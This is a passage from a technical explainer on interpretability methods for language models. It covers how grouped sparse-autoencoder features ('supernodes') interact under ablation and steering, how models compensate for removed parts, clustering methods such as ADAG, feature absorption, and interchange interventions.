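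The interaction also depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, the log-odds of the right one are 4, and two features each contribute 2. The probability of the right token is 98% with both features, 88% with one and 50% with neither. In log-odds, the interaction is zero. In probabilities, ablating either feature alone causes a drop of about 10 points and ablating both causes a drop of 48, so the features look like backups for each other.

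### Interactions between real features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ran a large version of this experiment. On each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them and measured the model's behaviour, for 384 subsets in all. They fitted an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect, to the results from 256 of the subsets and used it to predict the results for the other 128. They did this for six behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

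The additive model usually fit well. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left a median of about 2% of the variation unexplained. Across all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, its ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding an interaction term for each pair of features raised that average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in every combination. Factual recall, which supernode diagrams often describe, was less additive than copying or subject–verb agreement in all three models.

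Ma and colleagues chose these 16 features because they were the most active, regardless of what they represent. If the effects of such features nearly add up, a researcher who finds that the effects of the features in her "Texas" box add up has learned very little about whether those features belong together.

Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 ways and measured the effect on 1,400 exam-style questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise terms still left 39%. Anyone who steers a whole group should measure the joint effect directly, because the single effects predict it poorly.

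Features with related meanings may combine differently from features picked by activity. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports results for 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, in a model of single cells rather than text. Joint ablation always had a smaller effect than the sum of the two single ablations, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy, but research on language models often uses that word when joint ablation has a larger effect than the sum, because either member could have compensated for the loss of the other. It is therefore safer to report whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum than to call the result redundancy.

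A ratio below 1 can also come from how a researcher measures effects. For example, two features might act equally strongly on separate downstream quantities, with no interaction. If she measures an effect by the length of the vector of changes, the joint effect is √2 times a single one, so the ratio is 0.71. Adding up signed changes separately for each quantity avoids this problem.

Joint ablation is also easy to misread when the members are alternatives. In a standard test called indirect object identification, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is given a text such as "Mary and John went to a shop. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features in this model that each respond to one particular name. Ablating one lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for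 a token) when the feature's preferred name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. With fifteen such features ablated at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The paper attributes this to other pathways in the network, which may be right, but a group of alternatives would give much the same result without any backup pathways. On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", only the "Mary" feature has much effect, so ablating the other fourteen adds little, and accuracy doesn't fall until the correct name loses its lead.

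When a group's members are active together, ablating them jointly can have a large effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the nine matter jointly, but it doesn't show whether they combine as a sum, a maximum or a minimum, which also requires measuring the accuracy drop from ablating each feature alone.

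### Members in different layers

The toy cases assumed that ablating one member leaves the other unchanged. But supernodes often contain features from several layers, and an early member can activate a later one, as in the chain of Copenhagen features. Let the output be a1 + a2 again, but let the second member copy the first. Ablating the first member removes both contributions, so the output drops by 2. Ablating the second lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The interaction is −1, even though the output is a sum.

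Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small among attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass its position to later heads, which use it to make the model less likely to predict that name. All 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head had a negative interaction. "Ablation" here means replacing a head's activations with those it has on a different prompt. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) has three more cases from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each pairing a head with an MLP in another layer. In all three, the drop from ablating both differed appreciably from the sum of the separate drops.

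Whether an experiment picks up this kind of feeding depends on how the researcher edits the model. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose the features to edit, a factor M, and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, start from the saved MLP output and change each chosen feature's contribution to M times its normal size.
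4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the model onwards from the last layer of the range, keeping the attention patterns fixed.

MLPs inside the range can't respond to the edit, though later layers can. This restriction avoids counting part of a feature's effect twice. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and if the change were added at each of them while the model runs, the change at layer 2 might already affect layer 3 before the change at layer 3 was added.

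Their other method, iterative patching, lets an edit affect later features within the range. After changing a feature, the researcher recomputes the later features that read from the edited layers and repeats this up to the end of the range. She then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. Each round of encoding and decoding adds error, which can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges because the edit is more precise.

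The two methods can give different interactions for the same group. In the example with a copied member, suppose both features lie inside the range. Under constrained patching, ablating the first leaves the second's contribution at its saved value, so each single drop is 1, the joint drop is 2, and the interaction is 0. Under iterative patching, the interaction is −1. The definition of one variable requires changing one member while holding the others fixed, and constrained patching comes closer to doing this. Iterative patching comes closer to showing what the model would have done if the feature had never been active.

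Constrained patching has a drawback of its own, which is that the range matters. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph work mostly through "say _A" and other boxes from layer 13 onwards. If the range extends into those layers, it fixes the MLP outputs that should have changed, and the measured effect shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each supernode, the end of the range that reduced the answer's score most. That is reasonable for finding out whether a box matters at all, but it makes the sizes of two boxes' effects hard to compare. (Some of the effects on the next features along are also close to guaranteed when attention patterns are fixed.)

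### Compensation from outside the group

When researchers remove part of a model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda studied it more systematically in 2024. According to the summary in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the recovery is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt, and rescaling in the model's final normalisation step explains at most 30% of it.

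A group's members can look like backups for each other when it is actually the rest of the model that compensates for their loss. If the rest of the model can compensate for a small loss but not a large one, ablating any member alone will cause almost no drop, while ablating them all together will cause a large one. This result matches the maximum in the table, although the members' contributions may simply add.

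Gong and colleagues measured how much backup heads can compensate for removed heads in GPT-2 small. Much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name comes from three heads. Removing all three lowered that lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

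They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measure taken one component at a time, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone. To find backups, they first remove the main components, then look for parts whose ablation now has a larger effect. Supernodes have the same problem, because an attribution graph contains only features active on the unedited prompt. A feature that would take over if the "Texas" supernode were removed may not be in the graph.

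The model's response also depends on which components are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched for other sets of three heads whose removal was equally harmful, but removing these did not reveal the known backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that, in a vision model, random disturbances of the same size as the ablation didn't produce the same compensation. A matched random control therefore can't be relied on to subtract out the compensation that follows the tested group's removal.

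Even the group of "backup heads" is mixed. Researchers gave these eight heads one label because of how they behaved after one kind of ablation, but the heads respond differently from one another to a second kind. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's effect with the main heads intact and then with them ablated. Three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect either way. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that had been hurting performance, at −0.36, began to help, at +0.24.

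Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation isn't a reaction to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict, and many later units opposed those neurons even when the model was unedited. Weakening the main signal also weakened this opposition, which looks like a repair. Within the normal range of activations, a later unit's contribution changed almost linearly with the main signal. Of the 81 units they could test, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main signal.

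If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some compensation is proportional to the damage. It would then shrink single and joint drops by the same fraction, so it couldn't create an interaction where there was none. The group would look weaker than it is, but additive effects would still look additive. However, this straight-line relationship fails for large edits. In models with two main neurons, small edits to both also moved the later units by more than the two separate edits combined. Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly with true-or-false statements, but they also tested the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed the straight line, all of them opposing the main signal. The other three didn't follow it, so the explanation may not cover every backup.

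Ablating more parts of a model can reduce the damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads known to perform the name task in GPT-2 small, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. With the 26 heads gone, the remaining heads were pushing towards the wrong name, so ablating them too restored part of the lead.

### Zero, mean and resampled baselines

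To ablate something, a researcher has to put some value in its place. The common choices are zero, the average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues place all three on one scale. For a pair of matched prompts, one true and one false, let m be the midpoint of a neuron's two activations and Δ the other prompt's activation minus this one's. Replacing the activation with v is then a dose of

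λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 erases the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, setting it to the average, 2, is a dose of 0, and setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past a full swap. So "removing" the neuron by zeroing it would push the model further towards "false" than swapping in its value from the false statement would.

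Whether an ablation shows an effect can depend on the value used to replace the original output. In one small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting an attention head's output to zero cut the activation of a feature for repeated phrases by 57%, while setting it to its average raised the activation by 7%.

Zero is a more natural baseline for features than for heads, since any one feature is inactive on most text. But setting all the "Texas" features to zero on a prompt about Dallas may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. We can take the interaction more seriously if it keeps its sign when the features are set to their average values, or to their values on other prompts, instead of zero. If the researcher uses values from other prompts, she should draw many, because how much she changes each feature depends on which prompt she picks.

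Compensation also occurs without zeroing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, other changes restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead, including 0.51 from larger contributions by the remaining components. The paper also found compensation when heads were only weakened by storing their weights less precisely.

### Steering groups of unequal strength

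Steering can reveal effects that ablation misses. If five features promote the same behaviour, ablating one leaves the other four active, but steering one upward can still produce the behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason for steering features instead of ablating them. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to. However, steering shows what a feature can do when pushed, which may be more than it does on the prompt without steering.

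Steering a whole group works best when all its members push the outcome in the same direction. Arora and colleagues designed their automatic clustering to separate features with opposing output effects, because mixing them dilutes the effect of steering the cluster. This rule is useful for building a control, but a group that breaks it may still be one variable. For example, if two members have effects (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the group's value is a1 − a2, which doesn't change when a1 and a2 are raised equally. A null result from uniform steering is therefore not evidence against the group being one variable.

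In other cases, steering one member works better than steering the whole group. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses steering to correct answers that don't follow the text a model has been given. In Gemma-2-9B, steering certain single features corrected more answers than steering all the selected features at once. The paper attributes this to members interfering with one another, but the combined steering may also have been too strong. Distinguishing these explanations would require steering the group at several strengths, including one equal to the best single feature's.

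The opposite result needs the same caution. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features that are active together, then ablated and amplified the groups to change which country or relation a model answered about. They found that groups captured these concepts more fully than individual features did. We would expect this if the features share a job, but changing five features at once usually has a larger effect than changing one, even if they don't.

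The acronym experiments show how much the strength of an intervention matters. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompt that the model completes with "DAG" and set every feature in a supernode to −1 times its normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced "say DA_", as the graph predicts. But suppressing "say _A" barely affected the answer, and they had to use a factor of −5 to see an effect.

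They explain that a supernode's strength depends on how many features it has (one for "say _A", six for "say D_") and how strong each feature's edges are. "Say _A" also affects the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_". The weak result at −1 is therefore not evidence that "say _A" is a worse group or a less important step.

Steering a feature by a factor of M changes its contribution by M − 1 times its normal size, so ablation (M = 0) changes it by −1, a factor of −1 changes it by −2, and a factor of −5 changes it by −6. If all the features had equal contributions, steering the six "say D_" features at −1 would make a total change of −12 times one feature's normal contribution. The single "say _A" feature would have to be steered at −11 to match that.

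Ameisen and colleagues multiply feature activations by negative factors because ablating a feature often changes too little. This is partly because constrained patching over a range of layers can't easily include everything a feature does. They call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc". Feature activations are never negative in ordinary text, so a large negative factor puts the model in a state it would never otherwise enter. The result can show that a direction matters, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature was contributing at its normal strength.

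Before comparing two groups, a researcher should match them on at least layer range and total change, measured by either the length of the added vector or the graph's predicted effect on the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has two useful controls of this kind, though its main experiments swap one entity for another. One control uses the same number of unrelated features from the same layers. The other ignores the labels and takes the most influential nodes in the graph until their total influence matches that of the tested group. If a labelled group beats only the first control, its effect may come from having influential members, whatever their meaning.

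### Do a few members carry the whole effect?

Two or three members can account for the whole effect of a joint ablation. A researcher can check for this by ablating part of the group and comparing the result with ablating all of it.

Marks and colleagues introduced a method called SHIFT in 2024. They trained a classifier on top of a small language model to tell nurses' biographies from professors', using examples in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier learned to rely on gender, so it was only 63% accurate on balanced data. They then ablated 55 features that people had judged irrelevant to profession, mostly ones about gender, and accuracy rose. In a later replication, ablating all 55 raised accuracy to 88.5%. Ablating only the ten features found directly after the embedding layer, where the model has just looked up each token, raised it to 85.6%, achieving almost nine-tenths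 of the improvement.

Ablating the other 45 features and leaving the ten alone gave 84%. Ablating either part of the group therefore produced most of the gain, even though the two parts share no features. This is probably because the early features feed the later ones, so cutting the path at either end removes much of the signal. If the replication had tested only the ten, it would have shown that they were enough, but not whether the other 45 also had an effect.

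The choice of outcome matters here too. Ablating the ten features and ablating the 45 seem to have almost the same effect on average accuracy, but their effects clearly differ for the people the method was meant to help. On the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst, accuracy was 76% after ablating all 55 features, 72.3% after ablating the ten, and 58.5% after ablating the 45.

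Ablating subsets of increasing size is more informative than ablating a single subset. In the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the task was to repeat the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ablating the five features most associated with the task lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, ten by 4.7, 25 by 8.9 and 50 by 10.1, while ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than one point. The effect is spread over dozens of features, though most of the second 25 add little. Ablating only the full 50 would have shown a large effect compared with the control, but not whether five features or fifty had produced it.

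## Do the members have the same effects downstream?

A joint ablation measures how much a group matters for one outcome, but almost any set of features can look like one variable when only one outcome is measured. A more direct test is to change one member at a time, hold the others fixed, and record the effects on many downstream features and output tokens. We can call each member's list of effects its effect profile. If the members all contribute to one quantity, their profiles should be proportional to each other.

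### Comparing effect profiles

The crudest comparison is by sign: do two members raise and lower the same things? Cosine similarity is more precise. It is 1 for parallel profiles, 0 for profiles at right angles and −1 for exactly opposed ones, and it ignores how strong the members are. For a whole group, a researcher can also ask how much of the variation in the profiles lies along one shared direction. Here are all three measures for pairs of invented members with two downstream outcomes:

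| Profiles | Signs | Cosine | Share along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | agree | 1 | 100% |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | agree | 0.8 | 90% |
| (2, 1) and (−2, −1) | opposed | −1 | 100% |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | no conflict | 0 | 99% |

Comparing signs doesn't distinguish the first two pairs, and the share of variation covered by a single direction can also mislead. The members with profiles (10, 0) and (0, 1) affect entirely different things, but a single direction covers nearly all the variation because one member's effect is ten times stronger.

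Rescaling every profile to the same length fixes this, but it also gives weak, noisy members as much weight as strong ones. The share for a pair is then (1 + |cosine|)/2, so two completely unrelated members score 50%, while ten would score 10%. A share of 50% is therefore no evidence of unity in a pair, though it would be surprisingly high in a group of ten.

The result also depends on the list of outcomes. If the list includes all six "say D_" features from the acronym graph, an effect on that one letter counts six times.

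Reading profiles from the attribution graph itself takes the least compute. All the edges leaving a feature are multiplied by the same activation, so the activation doesn't affect the cosine. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates with real ablations on 20 prompts. The estimated influence of one feature on another, including indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. That is fairly good, but both quantities were unsigned, so the correlation doesn't show how often the graph gets the direction of an effect right.

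Edges also leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends, so two members could have identical edges even if only one of them redirects attention. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention patterns. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* built its groups from graphs with frozen attention but tested them with attention free to change, and suggests that this mismatch caused some of its failures.

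Comparing effects across many inputs brings in another problem, because members may not be active on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a causal similarity that multiplies two features' effects on each input, averages over inputs and normalises the result. They prove that, when the rest of the model is linear,

causal similarity = co-activation × cosine of the two effects

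where co-activation runs from 0, for features that are never active together, to 1. Two features that are never active together therefore score 0, even if their effects are identical whenever they occur.

Suppose one broad feature splits into four narrow ones, each active on a separate set of inputs that accounts for a quarter of the broad feature's squared activation. All five have the same direction. Each narrow feature has a similarity of 0.5 to the broad one and 0 to the other three, so a program that grouped features by this score could separate the features a person would want to merge. For split features, it is better to compare only the directions of the effects, measuring each feature's effect on inputs where that feature is active.

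Comparing the features' directions in the dictionary can't replace measuring their effects. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two features with directions at right angles can have identical effects on the output if later computation treats those directions alike.

It is also safest to compare members on the same prompt, because even a single feature's effects may vary between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablates single features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the model's scores for every token. Few features had effects in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying mostly had scattered effects, as you might expect when the word to copy is different each time. If two members have dissimilar effects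 on two different prompts, a researcher should first check whether each member's own effects are any more similar across those prompts.

### Same group value, different mix

Similar profiles suggest that one member could replace another. A stricter test is to make the replacement and see whether anything changes:

1. Choose the group value in advance, for example a weighted sum of the members' activations.
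2. Raise some members and lower others so that the group value stays the same, keeping each activation within its usual range.
3. Record every downstream feature and output in the explanation.
4. Make an edit of the same size that does change the group value, and compare the two results.

If three members have activations 4, 3 and 2 and the group value is their unweighted sum, changing them to 2, 3 and 4 keeps the value at 9, so nothing downstream should change if the group acts as one variable. A group of n members has n − 1 independent ways to change the activations without changing their sum, so one swap that leaves everything downstream unchanged is weak evidence when the group is large.

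In the earlier example, the two members have profiles (2, 1) and (1, 2). Raising the first by one unit and lowering the second by one unit keeps the sum fixed but changes the outcomes by (1, −1). Raising both by one unit changes the outcomes by (3, 3). Changing the mix therefore has a third as large an effect as changing the sum, and reporting that ratio is more useful than reporting only that the group failed the test. Real groups will almost never show exactly zero change when the sum is fixed, so the researcher has to decide how much change is tolerable.

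The plain sum may also be the wrong summary, since members differ in strength. One solution is to weight each member by its effect on a single outcome. If one "Texas" feature raises the score for "Austin" twice as much per unit as another, a researcher can lower the stronger feature by one unit and raise the weaker by two. These amounts are chosen so that the score for "Austin" should barely change, and the test is whether anything else does. If features for Texan food or Texan politics change, the two members are interchangeable only for "Austin".

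Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues report the fixed-value test in their main experiments on groups. Both teams multiply every member by the same factor, which changes the group's value but not its mix. Ameisen and colleagues did steer the "Analytics" features one at a time, but they measured only the score for "DAG", to find the layers through which those features act. Someone may have run the fixed-value test under another name. A related method, causal scrubbing, replaces parts of a model's state with states from other inputs, choosing replacements that should preserve the model's behaviour if an explanation is right.

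### What an arrow between supernodes hides

Without a member-by-member comparison, a reader has only the arrows between boxes to go on. As a formula, the weighted average that Ameisen and colleagues use for the arrow from a source supernode S to a target supernode T is

weight(S→T) = Σ_t f(t) × [Σ_s A′(s→t)] / Σ_t f(t)

Here s runs over the features in S and t over those in T. A′(s→t) is the weight of the edge from s to t, and f(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

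Suppose each supernode has two features and f is the same for both targets. Four very different sets of edges can give similarly simple arrows:

| Edges from member 1 | Edges from member 2 | Arrow | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | (−1, 3) | 2 | −0.71 |
| (3, −3) | (−3, 3) | 0 | −1 |

An arrow with a weight of 2 can connect a box of two identical members, a box of two members that each affect different targets, or a box whose members have largely opposing effects. An arrow can have a weight of 0 because four strong edges cancel, and the diagram may then omit a connection that ablating one member would reveal.

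The weighting f(t) can hide more of the difference between members. It suits a chain of target features, because the later ones get most of their input from earlier members of the same box. But suppose there are two targets, which get 90% and 10% of their input from outside the box. Member 1 has edges (4, 0) to them, and member 2 has edges (0, 1). The arrow is 3.7, of which member 2 supplies 0.1. If f were equal for both targets, the arrow would be 2.5 and member 2 would supply 0.5.

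The formula is still valid as a summary. A diagram could report the average cosine between members' edges next to each arrow with almost no extra work.

### ADAG: grouping by measured roles

Arora and colleagues used this kind of comparison to form groups in ADAG. They applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

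For every neuron on every prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile made of two lists:

input attribution to token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂y_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector for token i of the prompt, and y_j is the model's score for candidate answer j. The input list estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token, and the output list estimates how much the neuron adds to each leading answer's score. Analysts usually rely on example passages and promoted tokens, which can miss long-range influence. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

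To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, c. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

A harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are high. If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (c = 0.1), the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. If their effects point in opposite directions, the similarity is zero no matter how well their inputs match. ADAG then averages the similarity over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph, and assigns zero to pairs that never appear together.

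The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for sets of neurons with strong links inside and weak links outside. In matrix form, it computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where S holds the similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the neurons into k clusters. The researchers choose k by hand.

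They wanted clusters whose members have similar roles, which don't vary too much in size, and which don't mix members with opposing effects on the output. They measured similarity with the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one and runs from −1 to 1. For size, they used the standard deviation divided by the mean. For opposition, they counted the pairs within a cluster whose output contributions had opposite signs on every entry. The results for 16 and 64 clusters were:

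| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Fully opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| k-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward's method | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Simple spectral | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

Opposed pairs fall sharply, from 10–22% with simple methods to 0.1% or less with ADAG. But ADAG gives such pairs a similarity of zero from the start, so this result is more a check that the algorithm works as intended than a discovery about the model. The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't count two neurons as opposed even if they push in opposite directions on four out of five candidate answers.

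The silhouette scores are much weaker. A neuron with a score of 0.07 is only about 7% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. One variant of the algorithm reached 0.27 with 64 clusters, but its clusters were much more uneven in size and 5.2% of its pairs were fully opposed. So ADAG's boundaries are better than those of the simple alternatives, but many neurons fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well as their own.

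ADAG's notion of similarity also differs from what unity requires. ADAG would tend to separate two neurons that respond to different words but have the same effects, even though they could be interchangeable as causes. Its output lists cover only a handful of candidate answers, so neurons with the same effects on those answers could still have different effects on the model's intermediate computation.

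The labels don't show whether a cluster's members have the same effects either, because a language model writes them from the cluster's average profile. Arora and colleagues score an output label by how well its predictions correlate with the cluster's average contributions. The best output label for a hand-made "Texas" group scored 0.997, but a label can predict the average almost perfectly even when the members' effects differ.

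Arora and colleagues then set whole clusters to zero on the Dallas question. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Without a cluster for the first token of a capital city, the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Removing most of the other clusters did little. These results fit the labels well and are good evidence that the two clusters matter, but they all come from ablating entire clusters, so we can't tell whether every "Dallas Texas" neuron steers the model away from Oklahoma and Atlanta or whether different neurons rule out different states.

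*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a cruder safeguard, prompting GPT-5 mini to put features that promote a word, features that represent the concept, and features that suppress the word in separate supernodes. This should prevent the most obvious conflicts, but a supernode could still contain two "say Austin" features that affect other outcomes in different proportions.

### Absorption makes related features unequal

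Even features that look like pieces of one concept can have different effects because of how sparse autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature of Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a feature that responds to forms of "short" was active instead.

The researchers ablated features on the word "short" and found that the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They then removed the part of that feature that lay along a separately learned "starts with S" direction, and ablating what was left had no significant effect. So the model still represented the first letter of this word, but through the specific feature instead of the general one.

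Absorption happens because training favors using few features at once. Whenever "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so a dictionary with a separate feature for each fact has to activate both. It can activate only one by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features and proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature implies another. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

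Suppose an analyst groups the two features as "starts with S". They share an effect on the spelling task, but its size per unit of activation differs. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the general feature, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. A plain sum of activations would therefore be a poor group value. Even with the right weights, the fixed-value test should fail once the outcomes include meaning, because swapping five units of the "short" feature for one unit of the general one would keep the letter S but lose the idea of shortness.

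Absorption can be harder to recognise than ordinary splitting. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L", which people can easily recognise and merge if case doesn't matter. An absorbing feature carries an additional meaning, and its label may not show that it belongs in the group.

Absorption can also be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues model a dictionary in which a specific feature absorbs some fraction of a general feature's squared activation, and compare it with a dictionary that keeps the two features separate. In this idealised case, the best matching between the dictionaries recovers exactly that fraction. In a full dictionary, thousands of other features compete in the matching, so the estimate would be less exact. Suvorikova and colleagues also cite recent theory that traces several of these distortions to the training objective, which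 suggests that better labels alone won't remove them.

Other researchers have tried to break features into smaller parts using a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the feature directions of the first. According to Chanin and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues used one in 2024 to split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues continued this work in 2025 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found no dictionary size at which the features became a definitive set of units.

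If features have parts, two members can share some parts and differ in others. Suppose "Einstein" and "Planck" each consist of three orthogonal parts of equal length, and share "German" and "physicist" but not the first letter. The cosine between them is then 2/3. They would be interchangeable in an explanation of why the model answered "Germany", but not in an explanation of why it wrote a particular acronym. For such features, the shared part may be a better candidate for the causal variable than the group of whole features.

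### Members that differ by a rule

A group of alternative values, like the features for different states, should fail the test for parallel effects. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The days are alternative values of one variable, "which day".

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each day of the week, and the features' effects are seven vectors of equal length, evenly spaced around a circle. The effects of Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those of Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90. ADAG's rule would give Monday and Thursday a similarity of zero. A single direction explains only half the variation, and steering all seven features up together does nothing because their effects cancel. Two directions explain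 100% of the variation, but the group looks incoherent by every other measure in this comparison.

The effects differ by a rotation of about 51 degrees from one day to the next. A researcher can therefore fit the circle to the effects of six days and predict the effect of the seventh. She could not do this with a random collection of seven features.

A dictionary doesn't have to contain a separate feature for each day. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Bhalla and colleagues showed in 2026 that autoencoders can capture a curved shape either with a group of features that jointly span it or with features that each cover a small region. Two features at right angles could span the whole circle, and their combination would determine the day. An analyst who separated these features because their effects were unrelated would break up the variable.

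The fixed-value test also works for circles. In the idealised version, Sunday and Tuesday lie at equal angles on either side of Monday, and activating each of them at 0.80 gives the same point as activating Monday at 1. If later layers use only the position on the circle, replacing Monday with this mixture should change nothing. If the model instead shifts towards answers that suit Sunday or Tuesday, it is using the separate features and not just their combined position. Ordinary text would rarely produce this mixture, so a failure would count only against a claim that covers such artificial states.

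## Can the group's state be swapped in from another input?

A researcher who steers or ablates a group has to choose a state for it, and the model may never reach that state by itself. An interchange intervention instead takes the state from a second input. The researcher runs the model on both inputs, called the base and the source, then reruns it on the base with the group's activations set to their values from the source. If the group is the variable its label suggests, the model should respond as if only that variable's value had changed.

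### One swap, step by step

The usual diagram for the Dallas prompt contains a simple causal model in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. To test the "state" box with a Californian city:

1. Run the language model on the source, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and save the activations of the features in the "state" group.
2. Run it on the base, which has "Dallas" in place of "Oakland", but replace the group's activations with the saved ones and let later layers respond.
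3. In the simple causal model, leave the city as Dallas and set the state to California. The prediction is Sacramento.
4. Check whether the language model also answers Sacramento.

Suppose two Texas features have activations 5 and 3 on the base and 0 on the source, while a California feature has 0 on the base and 6 on the source. After the swap, the three activations are 0, 0 and 6. Swapping only the Texas features would just ablate them, so the group has to include features for both states. A "Texas" supernode from the Dallas graph is not enough for this test.

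Repeating the test on many pairs of inputs gives a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the two models give the same answer / all pairs tested

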